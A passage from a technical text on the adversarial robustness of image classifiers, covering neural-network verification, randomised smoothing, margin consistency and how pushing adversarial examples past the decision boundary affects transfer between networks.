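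Intervals lose the connection between the two units, which depend on the same inputs. Linear bounds keep part of it. If a unit's input y lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output lies between two straight lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,y \;\le\; \max(0, y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y - l).$$

Here l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper line is y/2 + 1. Replacing both units by their upper lines gives

$$F(x) \ge 2.5 - \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} - 1 - \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} - 1 = 0.5 - x_1 \ge -0.5.$$

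This is closer but still not positive. The largest ε for which linear bounds alone give a proof is 0.83.

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting uncertain units:

1. If the first unit is inactive, only the second can lower F. It outputs at most 2, so F is at least 0.5, which settles this branch.
2. If the first unit is active, its output is exactly $x_1 + x_2$, but the lower limit on F is still −0.5.
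3. Within the active branch, splitting the second unit leaves two linear functions, 2.5 − 2x₁ and 2.5 − x₁ − x₂. Both are at least 0.5.

The proof needs only three final cases instead of four. In a large network, most of the reduction comes from branches like the first, where a quick bound makes it unnecessary to check the combinations below it. In the worst case, the number of cases still grows exponentially.

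Weng and colleagues tested fast methods without splitting. Fast-Lin uses the two lines above, and Fast-Lip bounds the local Lipschitz constant. They ran both on fully connected networks and compared them with the product of layer constants and with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table shows average ℓ2 distances to a randomly chosen wrong class over 100 images:

| Network | Product of layer constants | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Attack (upper limit) |
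|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.402 | 0.590 | 0.633 | 1.878 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.102 | 0.270 | 0.439 | 2.039 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers | 0.0033 | 0.0142 | 0.0765 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers | 0.00029 | 0.0041 | 0.0594 | 0.973 |

For the seven-layer network, the upper limit is more than 3,000 times the distance certified by multiplying layer constants and 16 times the distance certified by Fast-Lin, which took about 17 seconds per image on a single processor core.

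The true distance shows whether the certificate or the attack causes most of the gap, and Weng and colleagues could calculate it with Reluplex for two tiny MNIST networks. With two layers of 20 units, the average ℓ∞ distances were 0.031 for Fast-Lin, 0.078 for the true minimum and 0.081 for the attack. With three layers, they were 0.023, 0.068 and 0.081. The certificates were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 3, while the attack was too high by 4% and 19%. Larger networks may behave differently.

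Even loose certificates can confirm that a defence works. For a three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer, adversarial training raised the average ℓ∞ distance certified by Fast-Lin from 0.022 to 0.173. On an undefended network of this kind, an attack had found perturbations averaging 0.148. The certified lower bound after training exceeds the attack's upper bound before it, so the boundary must have moved farther from the images on average, as long as the two experiments used comparable images.

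Modern verifiers combine these ideas and run them on graphics processors. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to tighten the final bound as much as possible, and uses the information from each split when computing the bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the 2026 verification competition, which α,β-CROWN won. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Many of these tasks concern aircraft, power grids or other controllers, so the total is not a success rate for image classifiers.

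The competition entry SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes, because it is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then bound propagation without any splitting. Its simple attack found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but it produced only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Most of the proofs required a better verifier, although part of the difference arose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer of the benchmarks.

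A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Some benchmarks include counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find, to catch tools that declare a network safe too readily. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. Different software can give different labels to an input extremely close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for the competition.

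### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network by replacing it with a classifier that is easier to certify. The standard version, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs the original network on them, and returns the most common label.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x receives the top label, and suppose p is above 0.5. If we shift x by r, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and some of them may leave the region of that label. Among all regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses its share fastest is a half-space with a flat border perpendicular to r. This follows from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma. If the flat border is at a distance D from x, then

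$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. After a shift of length $\|r\|_2$ towards the border, the share is $\Phi((D - \|r\|_2)/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until the shift reaches D. Every other region does at least as well, so the certified ℓ2 radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

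This radius holds for the smoothed classifier, not for the original network. The original may change its label at a distance of 0.001 from x even when 90% of the noisy copies receive the same label. To benefit from the guarantee, a user has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over many runs of the network for every image.

The noise is also much larger than the certified radius. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 27.7, about 43 times the radius of 0.64. The network has to classify images with this noise added, which usually requires training on noisy images and lowers accuracy. Larger noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

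Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so it has to be estimated from samples, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is 1.90. These are the largest radii possible with each number of copies, so using a hundred times as many copies raises the maximum by only about half.

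The certificate is strongest for ℓ2. In 3,072 dimensions, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.64 contains an ℓ∞ cube only if the cube limits the change in each pixel value to 0.64/√3,072, just under 3/255. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

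The verification competition has grown recently. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight participating teams, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. One of the new benchmarks in 2026 uses six convolutional networks from certified training, which makes networks easier to verify by including the bounds themselves in the training loss. Before the competition, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy:

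| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
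| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

If every remaining image was either misclassified or had a counterexample, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the last column. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this range is only about 1.3 percentage points wide for each network. At 2/255 it is much wider, too wide to determine which of the two networks is more robust. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one would overtake it if most of the images on which its verification timed out turned out to be safe.

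Reducing this uncertainty is expensive. The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks took about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

The certified networks are far more robust than the ordinary ResNet-18 that Redgrave and Czajka attacked, which misclassified every image at 8/255. But adversarially trained networks have much higher accuracy under attack than certified training can currently prove. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 network with about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, roughly twice the best certified accuracy in the table.

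These two figures belong to different networks, so the gap of nearly 40 points reflects more than the weakness of the verifier. For the adversarially trained network, 74% is an upper bound with no useful lower bound, because complete verification of such large networks is infeasible. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition had only two or three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60%, and their perturbation budget was just 1/255. For the certified network, the verifier left little unresolved at 8/255, so a better one could hardly raise the certified accuracy. The network's robust accuracy also cannot exceed its clean accuracy of 57.19%, which is well below 74%. Much of the gap therefore comes from the accuracy lost in training a network to have provable margins.

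## What the network's scores reveal about distance

An attack needs many passes through a network to estimate the input margin of one image, and a verifier can run for many minutes without reaching a result. The logit margin comes from the same single pass that classifies the image. If a large logit margin meant that the boundary was far away, users could identify fragile classifications with almost no extra computation.

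*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) treats the distance to the boundary as proportional to the largest logit. This cannot hold in general, because adding 100 to every logit raises the largest one without changing any label or probability. Adding a constant doesn't change the logit margin, but multiplying all logits by ten makes it ten times as large without moving the boundary.

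Rescaling affects all images alike and doesn't change their order, so logit margins could rank a network's images correctly by distance even though they are not distances. They do so in one simple case, where two equally common classes form round Gaussian clouds of equal spread. The best boundary is then flat and halfway between the clouds. At a distance r from it, a network that minimises cross-entropy perfectly has a logit margin of αr, where the constant α depends on the clouds. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) derives a score of tanh(αr/2) for a single logit trained with squared error instead. With α = 2, moving from r = 1 to r = 3 raises the cross-entropy score from 2 to 6, but the squared-error score only from 0.76 to 0.995. Both scores rank the images perfectly, although the squared-error score barely changes far from the boundary.

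### A steep slope near the boundary

The ranking can fail when F is steeper around some images than around others. Take a classifier whose input is a single number x:

$$F(x) = x - \max(0,\; 11x - 50).$$

F is positive between x = 0 and x = 5, and these two points are the decision boundary. It rises with a slope of 1 from x = 0 to about x = 4.55, then drops with a slope of −10.

| Input | Logit margin | Steepness | Input margin |
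|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x = 4.6 | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |

The input at 4.6 has twice the logit margin of the input at 2, but only a fifth of the input margin.

Dividing the logit margin by the steepness gives the right distances here. DeepFool uses this linear estimate at each step. Elsayed and colleagues built it into a training loss, described in *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), and also applied it to distances in hidden layers. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) subtracts instead of dividing. Its adjusted margin is the ordinary margin minus the most that a perturbation within the budget could remove if the classifier were linear. For a budget ε in an ordinary norm, the adjusted margin is $F(x) - \varepsilon \|\nabla F(x)\|_q$. With ε = 0.5, it is 1.5 at x = 2 and −1 at x = 4.6, which correctly marks the second input as fragile.

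Both corrections need a gradient, and both rely on the slope at the image continuing all the way to the boundary. A proof in *Neural Expansion* (2026) isolates the resulting error for a search in one fixed direction. Let m be the value of F at the image, s the rate at which F initially falls in that direction, and R the part of the change in F that the linear approximation misses. F reaches zero when m − st + R = 0, so the distance is

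$$t = \frac{m + R}{s}.$$

If R might be as large as m in absolute value, the logit margin and the slope together guarantee nothing.

The logit margin measures more directly how much the scores can change before the label does. Quantisation, for example, stores a network's weights with fewer bits, which shifts its logits slightly. An image keeps its label if the shift lowers F by less than the logit margin, however close the boundary is. But how far the boundary moves also depends on the steepness. A shift of 0.5 moves it by about 0.5 where the steepness is 1, and by about 0.05 where it is 10. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) therefore tracks the linear distance estimate as well as the logit margin.

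### Distance in the last feature layer

In most image classifiers, the last layer is linear. The earlier layers, called the feature extractor, turn the image x into a list of features z, and the last layer calculates each logit as $f_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$. The difference between two logits is then

$$f_i - f_j = (w_i - w_j) \cdot z + b_i - b_j,$$

which is linear in z. The formula for a flat boundary gives the exact distance from z to the border between classes i and j:

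$$\frac{f_i - f_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|_q}.$$

The margin in feature space is the smallest of these distances over all other classes j. If every pair of weight vectors is the same distance C apart, this margin equals the logit margin divided by C. Otherwise, the nearest border may be with a class other than the runner-up. Suppose the top three logits are 5, 3 and 2, and the top class's weight vector is 1 away from the runner-up's and 3 away from the third class's. The feature-space distances are then (5 − 3)/1 = 2 and (5 − 2)/3 = 1, so the border with the third class is closer.

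Even an exact distance in feature space is not a distance in pixels. For example, the classifier with one input can be written as $F = z_1 - z_2$, with features $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = \max(0, 11x - 50)$. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary in feature space is 1.41 for x = 2 and 2.83 for x = 4.6, although x = 4.6 is closer to the boundary in input space.

Part of the distortion comes from uneven stretching. Below x = 4.55, a change of 1 in the input moves the features by 1, and above it by about 11. The rest comes from points in the feature space that no input can produce. The nearest boundary point to the features (2, 0) is (1, 1), but no input produces it, since x = 1 has the features (1, 0). Inputs reach the boundary only at (0, 0) and (5, 5). In a deep network, the amount of stretching can also depend on the direction in which the pixels change.

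### Margin consistency

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, asked when the logit margin can replace the input margin for finding fragile images. They call a network margin-consistent if both margins put every pair of inputs in the same order:

$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2),$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the input margin and $d_{\text{out}}$ the logit margin.

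For a chosen distance ε, an input is fragile if its input margin is at most ε, and robust otherwise. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for the logit margin to separate the two groups perfectly for every ε and every finite set of inputs.

It is sufficient that both margins give the same order, because we can then set the threshold λ to the logit margin of the fragile input with the largest input margin. The inputs with a logit margin of at most λ are exactly the fragile ones. The same order is also necessary. If the order differs for some pair, as it does for x = 2 and x = 4.6 above, we can set ε to the smaller input margin, 0.4, so that x = 4.6 is fragile and x = 2 is not. The logit margin of x = 4.6 is 4, so any threshold high enough to include it also includes x = 2, whose logit margin is 2.

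The theorem covers all values of ε together. For a single value, a user only needs to separate the fragile group from the robust group, because the order within each group makes no difference.

Real networks satisfy the definition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation to measure how closely. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect consistency. At 0.85, the two margins give the same order for 92.5% of pairs, and at 0.28, for 64%.

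### Tests on 32 robust networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 robustly trained networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, and the researchers trained a few themselves. For each of the 10,000 test images, they compared the logit margin with an ℓ∞ input margin estimated by the FAB attack.

In 30 of the 32 networks, the rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 (the paper's text gives a maximum of 0.86). The researchers also set a threshold for each network that caught 95% of the images with an input margin of at most 8/255, and counted how many robust images it flagged by mistake. Flagging 95% of all images at random would give a false-alarm rate of 95%.

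| Training method and dataset | Rank correlation | False alarms | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper-based adversarial training, CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 12.4% | 28.9% |
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| MART, a variant of adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 29.8% | 39.1% |
| Xu and colleagues' method, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 82.6% | 41.4% |

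A network can be robust without being consistent, or the reverse. The network from Xu and colleagues had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks but the second-lowest correlation. One CIFAR-100 network had a correlation of 0.83 despite a robust accuracy of only 19%.

Correlations were similar in other settings, ranging from 0.66 to 0.80 for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations and from 0.63 to 0.78 for five ImageNet networks tested on 1,000 images.

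The thresholds confirm that the same logit margin can correspond to different distances in different networks. For a distance of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the 95% threshold was 1.20 in one network and 11.04 in another. A user therefore has to find each network's threshold by attacking a sample of images. Ngnawé and colleagues did this with 500 images, then estimated robust accuracy on the full test set by counting the correctly classified images with logit margins above the threshold. For most networks, 300 images were enough to bring the average error below two percentage points. The estimates were poor for the two networks with low correlations.

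All these correlations depend on how well FAB estimates the input margin, since each distance it finds is only an upper limit on the true margin. As a check, the researchers compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This is reassuring, but AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, and the check covers only one distance and doesn't test whether FAB ranks the images correctly.

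Random errors in FAB's distance estimates would weaken the correlation, so the true correlation could be stronger than reported. But if FAB overestimated distances mainly for images with large logit margins, the correlation would look stronger than it is. Computing exact distances with a complete verifier could distinguish these cases, though only for small networks.

### The two exceptions

Of the two networks with low correlations, one was trained with MMA and the other with the boundary-dynamics method of Xu and colleagues. Both methods are designed to enlarge input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues do not explain why the property fails in these networks, but their other measurements narrow the possible explanations.

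Most of the distortion must arise in the feature extractor rather than from unequal distances between the weight vectors. Replacing the logit margin with the exact margin in feature space, which corrects for those distances, raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.32 for the MMA network and from 0.43 to 0.45 for the other network.

The training goal may contribute. MMA training gives each image its own budget, which could leave the network much steeper around some images than others. Helper-based adversarial training, which was designed to reduce excessive margins, produced the highest correlation both on CIFAR-100 and among the ℓ2 networks. However, an MMA network trained for ℓ2 had a correlation of 0.66, the lowest of the ten ℓ2 networks but close to the next lowest, 0.69. Training for larger margins therefore does not always destroy the ranking.

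For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network, with five layers of 512 units, to predict the input margin from the features. It learned from 5,000 training images whose margins were estimated by an attack, with 1,000 of them set aside for validation. Its output, which they call a pseudo-margin, raised the rank correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 for the MMA network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. False alarms fell from 82.6% to 51.1% and from 83.4% to 33.0%, respectively.

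The features of both networks therefore contain information about distance that the logit margin does not capture. But the pseudo-margin was still a weaker guide to distance than the logit margin of any of the other 30 networks. It also inherits the errors of the attack that supplied its training data.

### Why a Lipschitz limit is not enough

A Lipschitz limit on the logits might seem to guarantee margin consistency, because it stops the scores from changing too fast. But it restricts the logit margin only from above. If F changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

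$$d_{\text{out}}(x) \le L \, d_{\text{in}}(x).$$

If L is 10, two images with input margins of 1 and 2 can have logit margins of at most 10 and 20. The logit margins could therefore be 8 and 3, which would wrongly suggest that the first image is farther from the boundary. A small logit margin can occur at any distance, since F may be nearly flat on the way to the boundary.

Preserving the order also requires a lower limit. Suppose the logit margin is always at least ℓ times the input margin, for some positive ℓ, and at most L times. If one image is more than L/ℓ times as far from the boundary as another, it must have the larger logit margin. With L = 10 and ℓ = 5, the order is certain only for images whose distances differ by more than a factor of two. If L and ℓ are equal, the order is always preserved.

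Ngnawé and colleagues explain their results similarly, suggesting that the feature extractors of consistent networks behave locally like an isometry, a map that multiplies all distances by the same factor, at least perpendicular to the boundary. In their measurements, images with larger input margins tended to have features further from those of their nearest adversarial example, and this feature distance rose with the logit margin. These correlations fit the hypothesis but do not show that the factor is constant.

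*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also sets out the Lipschitz certificate, which needs only the upper limit. The certificate can prove that an image with a large enough logit margin is robust, but a small margin does not prove that the image is fragile.

*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) uses a local version, in which the guaranteed radius depends on the ratio of the logit margin to the Lipschitz constant near the image. Its training loss encourages similar predictions for an image and a randomly altered copy. This reduces the average change in the probabilities, but the guarantee depends on the fastest possible change in the logits, so a network could reduce the average while its logits still change quickly in one direction.

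### Ordinary networks and misleading inputs

The main tests of margin consistency used only robustly trained networks. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that input margins may mean little in ordinary networks, because every image is fragile at the usual budget. But a ranking could be useful at smaller distances. For example, when Redgrave and Czajka attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 at 1/255, some images kept their correct label and others did not.

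Mickisch and colleagues provide indirect evidence from ordinary networks, in which misclassified images lay closer to the decision boundary. They suggest that distance could therefore help measure a prediction's uncertainty, but they leave open how it relates to the network's confidence. *RDI* (2025) uses statistics of a network's features to score its robustness, and almost all adversarially trained networks scored higher than their ordinary counterparts on five datasets. This score compares whole networks, so it cannot identify which images are fragile for a given network.

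Long training could also weaken the ranking. When training continues after a network stops making errors on the training images, the features of each class tend to gather around a single point, an effect called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all images of a class would have the same logit margin, whatever their distance from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues note that real networks do not collapse completely and think the remaining differences may carry the information about distance.

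*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends margin consistency to medical images but tests only part of it. The researchers trained classifiers on 203,226 patches from 143 microscope slides of lung tumours. They gave more weight to slides with small logit margins and added a loss term that keeps the features of different tumour types apart. They report rank correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, and interpret them as confirmation of margin consistency. But these correlations measure the agreement between feature space and logits, and some of that agreement is built in because, with a linear last layer, the margin in feature space is itself calculated from logit differences. The correlations do not cover the step from pixels to features, where most of the distortion in the two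 exceptions arose.

An attacker who knows about the score could also design inputs to mislead it. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such inputs to future research, but they checked the adversarial examples that FAB produced. In the network with standard adversarial training, 99% of these had logit margins of at most 0.06, far below the detection threshold of 11.04, so the detector would flag them as fragile. This is an easy test, because a minimum-norm attack such as FAB stops close to the boundary, where the logit margin is almost zero. An attacker using a larger perturbation can move farther into the wrong class's region until the logit margin exceeds the threshold.

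## Pushing an input further past the boundary

Depth past the boundary is the logit of the wrong class minus the highest other logit. It measures how far a perturbation has carried an image into the wrong class's region. Greater depth makes the misclassification harder to detect from the scores and less likely to be undone by incidental changes to the image. It also requires a larger perturbation, but how much larger is difficult to predict.

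### Three meanings of a strong attack

Researchers may call an attack strong because it finds smaller perturbations, succeeds on more images within a fixed budget, or takes images deeper into the wrong class. An attack can be strong in one sense and weak in another. In the linear example with a score of 0.6, a minimum-norm attack ends at a depth of zero, while a fixed-budget attack at 8/255 ends at a depth of 0.36. Both count as one success at that budget. The minimum-norm attack is better for measuring the input margin, but its result is much easier to undo.

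For a linear classifier, moving further in the same direction always takes the input deeper past the boundary. In deep networks, the size of a perturbation is a less reliable guide to depth. Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) found this in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, which studied networks that detect whether someone has edited a photograph. They first let each attack run until the perturbation reached a set size, but a larger perturbation did not necessarily produce a stronger attack. They attributed this to the intricate shape of the boundary. They then stopped each attack only when the wrong class led by a chosen amount c, and counted the attack as a failure if it never reached that lead.

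### Why the smallest perturbation is easily undone

Rounding can erase a very small perturbation. If a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1 is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by 0.0018, or 0.46 of one level out of 255, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file rounds every value back to its original level. The smallest adversarial perturbations for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are about this long. Real perturbations are uneven, so rounding usually removes only part of them, but even that can move an example that has barely crossed the boundary back to the original side. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method with a step of 0.1, which is more than 25 levels.

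Noise can similarly undo a perturbation that only just crosses the boundary. If a perturbed image lies a distance D past a flat boundary, it keeps its wrong label under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ with probability $\Phi(D/\sigma)$, by the formula behind randomised smoothing. With σ = 0.01, or about 2.5 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, the probability is 54% for D = 0.001, 84% for D = 0.01 and 99.9% for D = 0.03. For an image exactly on the boundary, it is 50% however weak the noise is.

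An input that is farther past the boundary is more likely to keep its wrong label when the image changes, and greater depth, measured as a logit margin, helps preserve that label when the network changes.

Li and colleagues measured how often minimum-norm adversarial examples made for one network also fool another. They trained two networks with the same architecture to detect median filtering, a common smoothing operation, using a different collection of photographs for each. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the first network and stopped it just past the boundary, only 0.2% of the examples also fooled the second.

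### The confidence parameter κ

Carlini and Wagner's attack can aim for a chosen depth. With the confidence parameter κ, the misclassification term in its objective becomes, for a wrong class j,

$$\max\Big(-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq j} f_k(x+r) - f_j(x+r)\Big).$$

With κ = 0, the term stops falling as soon as class j has the highest logit, whereas with κ = 20 it keeps falling until class j leads by 20. After that, only the length of the perturbation affects the objective. Li and colleagues found that a standard implementation doesn't always reach a lead of κ, so they applied their stopping rule to this attack too.

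We can estimate the cost by treating the logits as linear. Suppose the logit of the original class exceeds that of class j by 10, and the boundary between them lies at a distance of 1. The gap then closes by 10 per unit of distance. To reach a depth of 20, it has to change by 30 in total, which takes a distance of 3. In general, for an initial gap m and a distance ρ to the boundary, the estimate is

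$$\rho\left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{m}\right).$$

The relative increase in distance depends on κ/m, so κ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the network's logits. If we multiply every logit by 100, the same κ of 20 adds only 2% to the distance.

The required perturbation also grows in proportion to the distance to the boundary. If κ is twice the initial gap, an image with an ℓ∞ distance of 1/255 needs a change of 3/255, well within the usual budget of 8/255. An image with a distance of 8/255 needs 24/255, which viewers would probably notice. Pushing an input well past the boundary therefore takes a larger perturbation on a robust network than on an ordinary one.

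### Where the linear estimate fails

Carlini and Wagner found that the target logit rises almost linearly on the way to an adversarial example, which provides some support for this estimate. On the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation between the logit and the distance travelled was above 0.9.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A correlation above 0.9 allows a lot of curvature, since even t³ has a correlation of 0.92 with t between 0 and 1. More importantly, these examples used κ = 0, so the lines ended at about the boundary, and the extra perturbation needed to go further depends on how the logits change beyond it.

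The three formulas below describe how the gap between the original class and the target class might change with the distance t. All three start at 10 and fall almost linearly to zero at t = 1.

| Gap at distance t | Distance for depth 10 | Distance for depth 20 | Distance for depth 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 9t − t² | 1.84 | 2.59 | 2.66 |
| 10 − 10t | 2 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 10 − 11t + t² | 2.30 | 5 | never reached |

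With the last formula, the wrong class's lead peaks at 20.25 and then shrinks. To increase the lead further, the attack would have to change direction, and it might not find one that works.

The limits on pixel values can flatten the logits in this way. A value that has reached 0 or 1 can't move further in the same direction. If all weights have equal size and half of the values have reached their limits, each further step adds half as much depth.

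Attacks that follow the gradient of the loss rather than of the logits can also stall because that gradient becomes very small, which is also why defensive distillation looked robust. With two classes, the gradient of the target class's cross-entropy is proportional to the probability that the network gives the other class. That probability is 0.7% at a depth of 5 and about two in a billion at a depth of 20. Li and colleagues mention this as another obstacle to controlling depth.

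Their measurements show how much the cost can vary. They report the size of a perturbation as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which a drop of 6 decibels means that the root-mean-square change has doubled. The table converts these averages to grey levels out of 255. The examples come from the Carlini-Wagner attack on two networks that detect median filtering, a small one called BSnet and the larger VGG-16, and the last column gives the share that also fooled a network with a different architecture:

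| Attacked network | Required depth | Typical change, in levels | Fooled the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSnet | 0 | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| BSnet | 50 | 0.63 | 56.0% |
| BSnet | 80 | 1.04 | 74.0% |
| BSnet | 100 | 1.40 | 83.6% |
| VGG-16 | 0 | 0.09 | 8.4% |
| VGG-16 | 12 | 0.47 | 50.6% |
| VGG-16 | 12.5 | 0.68 | 70.1% |
| VGG-16 | 13 | 1.00 | 91.2% |

On BSnet, the perturbation grew roughly in proportion to the required depth, as the linear estimate predicts. But on VGG-16, raising the depth from 12 to 13 doubled the perturbation. The logits had apparently begun to level off by that point, so extrapolating from smaller depths would have badly underestimated the perturbation needed.

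### Depth and transfer

A perturbation transfers when it is computed on one network and also fools another. Carlini and Wagner tested whether pushing an input further past the boundary makes transfer more likely. They trained two networks of the same design on MNIST, each on half of the training data, and attacked one of them while raising the attack's confidence margin, κ, from 0 to 40. The share of examples that also fooled the other network rose linearly until κ reached about 20, then stayed close to 100%.

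Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with a second network trained by defensive distillation. The transfer rate again reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. The attack never used the distilled network's gradients, so the gradient masking that had defeated earlier attacks did not protect against it. They recommend this test for any new defence. The size of a perturbation that transfers is also an upper bound on the second network's input margin, though usually a loose one.

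Through results like these, κ became known as a way to control transfer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, describe an attack that alternates between shrinking the perturbation and changing the label. They include κ in the label-changing step, state that a larger κ strengthens transfer, and suggest leaving it at 0 when transfer is not being tested.

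Li and colleagues tested the idea on harder cases. Their detectors looked for median filtering, resizing or added noise in greyscale patches of 128 × 128 pixels. They used three architectures and two collections of photographs, so the attacked network and the other network could differ in architecture, training data or both. For each combination, they perturbed 500 edited patches to make them pass as unedited, using four attacks and several required depths past the boundary.

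Greater depth usually raised the transfer rate considerably. Between different architectures, the rate for median filtering rose from 0–27% at zero depth to 84–97% at the greatest depth tested. For resizing it rose from at most 2% to 52–84%, but the perturbations were larger, typically around 8 levels compared with less than 2 for median filtering.

In a few cases, more depth made transfer worse. For one pair of resizing detectors, the transfer rate of the Carlini-Wagner examples rose to 85.2% at a depth of 80, then fell to 80.4% at 100. Li and colleagues suggest that some images had moved far enough to cross the second network's boundary twice, which restores the correct label when there are only two classes. For another pair of resizing detectors, no depth within the permitted distortion raised the transfer rate above about 20%, which Li and colleagues attribute to gradients that had almost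 vanished.

The earlier table also suggests that κ is not the best quantity to compare across networks. Perturbations of about one level transferred in 74% of cases from BSnet, where κ was 80, and in 91% from VGG-16, where κ was 13. The size of the perturbation roughly indicates the transfer rate in both cases, whereas κ alone would be misleading. Because the two rows involve different target networks, they are not enough to establish which quantity matters more.

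### Two boundaries instead of one

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, explain transfer by the position of the decision boundaries. A perturbation that fools one network also fools a second exactly when a decision boundary of the second network also separates the original image from the perturbed one. This follows from the definition of transfer, but it helps explain when pushing an input further past the first network's boundary is useful.

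Suppose network A's boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 1 from an image, with an initial gap of 10. Network B's boundary is also flat, at a distance of 1.5, but B's boundary may be tilted relative to A's. We move the image straight towards A's boundary and continue until we reach B's:

| Angle between the boundaries | Distance needed to fool B | Depth on A at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.5 | 5 |
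| 60° | 3 | 20 |
| 80° | 8.6 | 76 |
| 90° | never | never |

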